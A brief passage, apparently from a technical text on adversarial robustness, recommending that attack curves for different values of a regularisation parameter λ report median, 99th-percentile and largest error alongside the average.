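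Attack curves for different values of λ should therefore show the median, 99th percentile and largest error as well as the average. If a larger λ lowers the median but not the 99th percentile, it has mainly flattened the function where the attacker could already do little damage.
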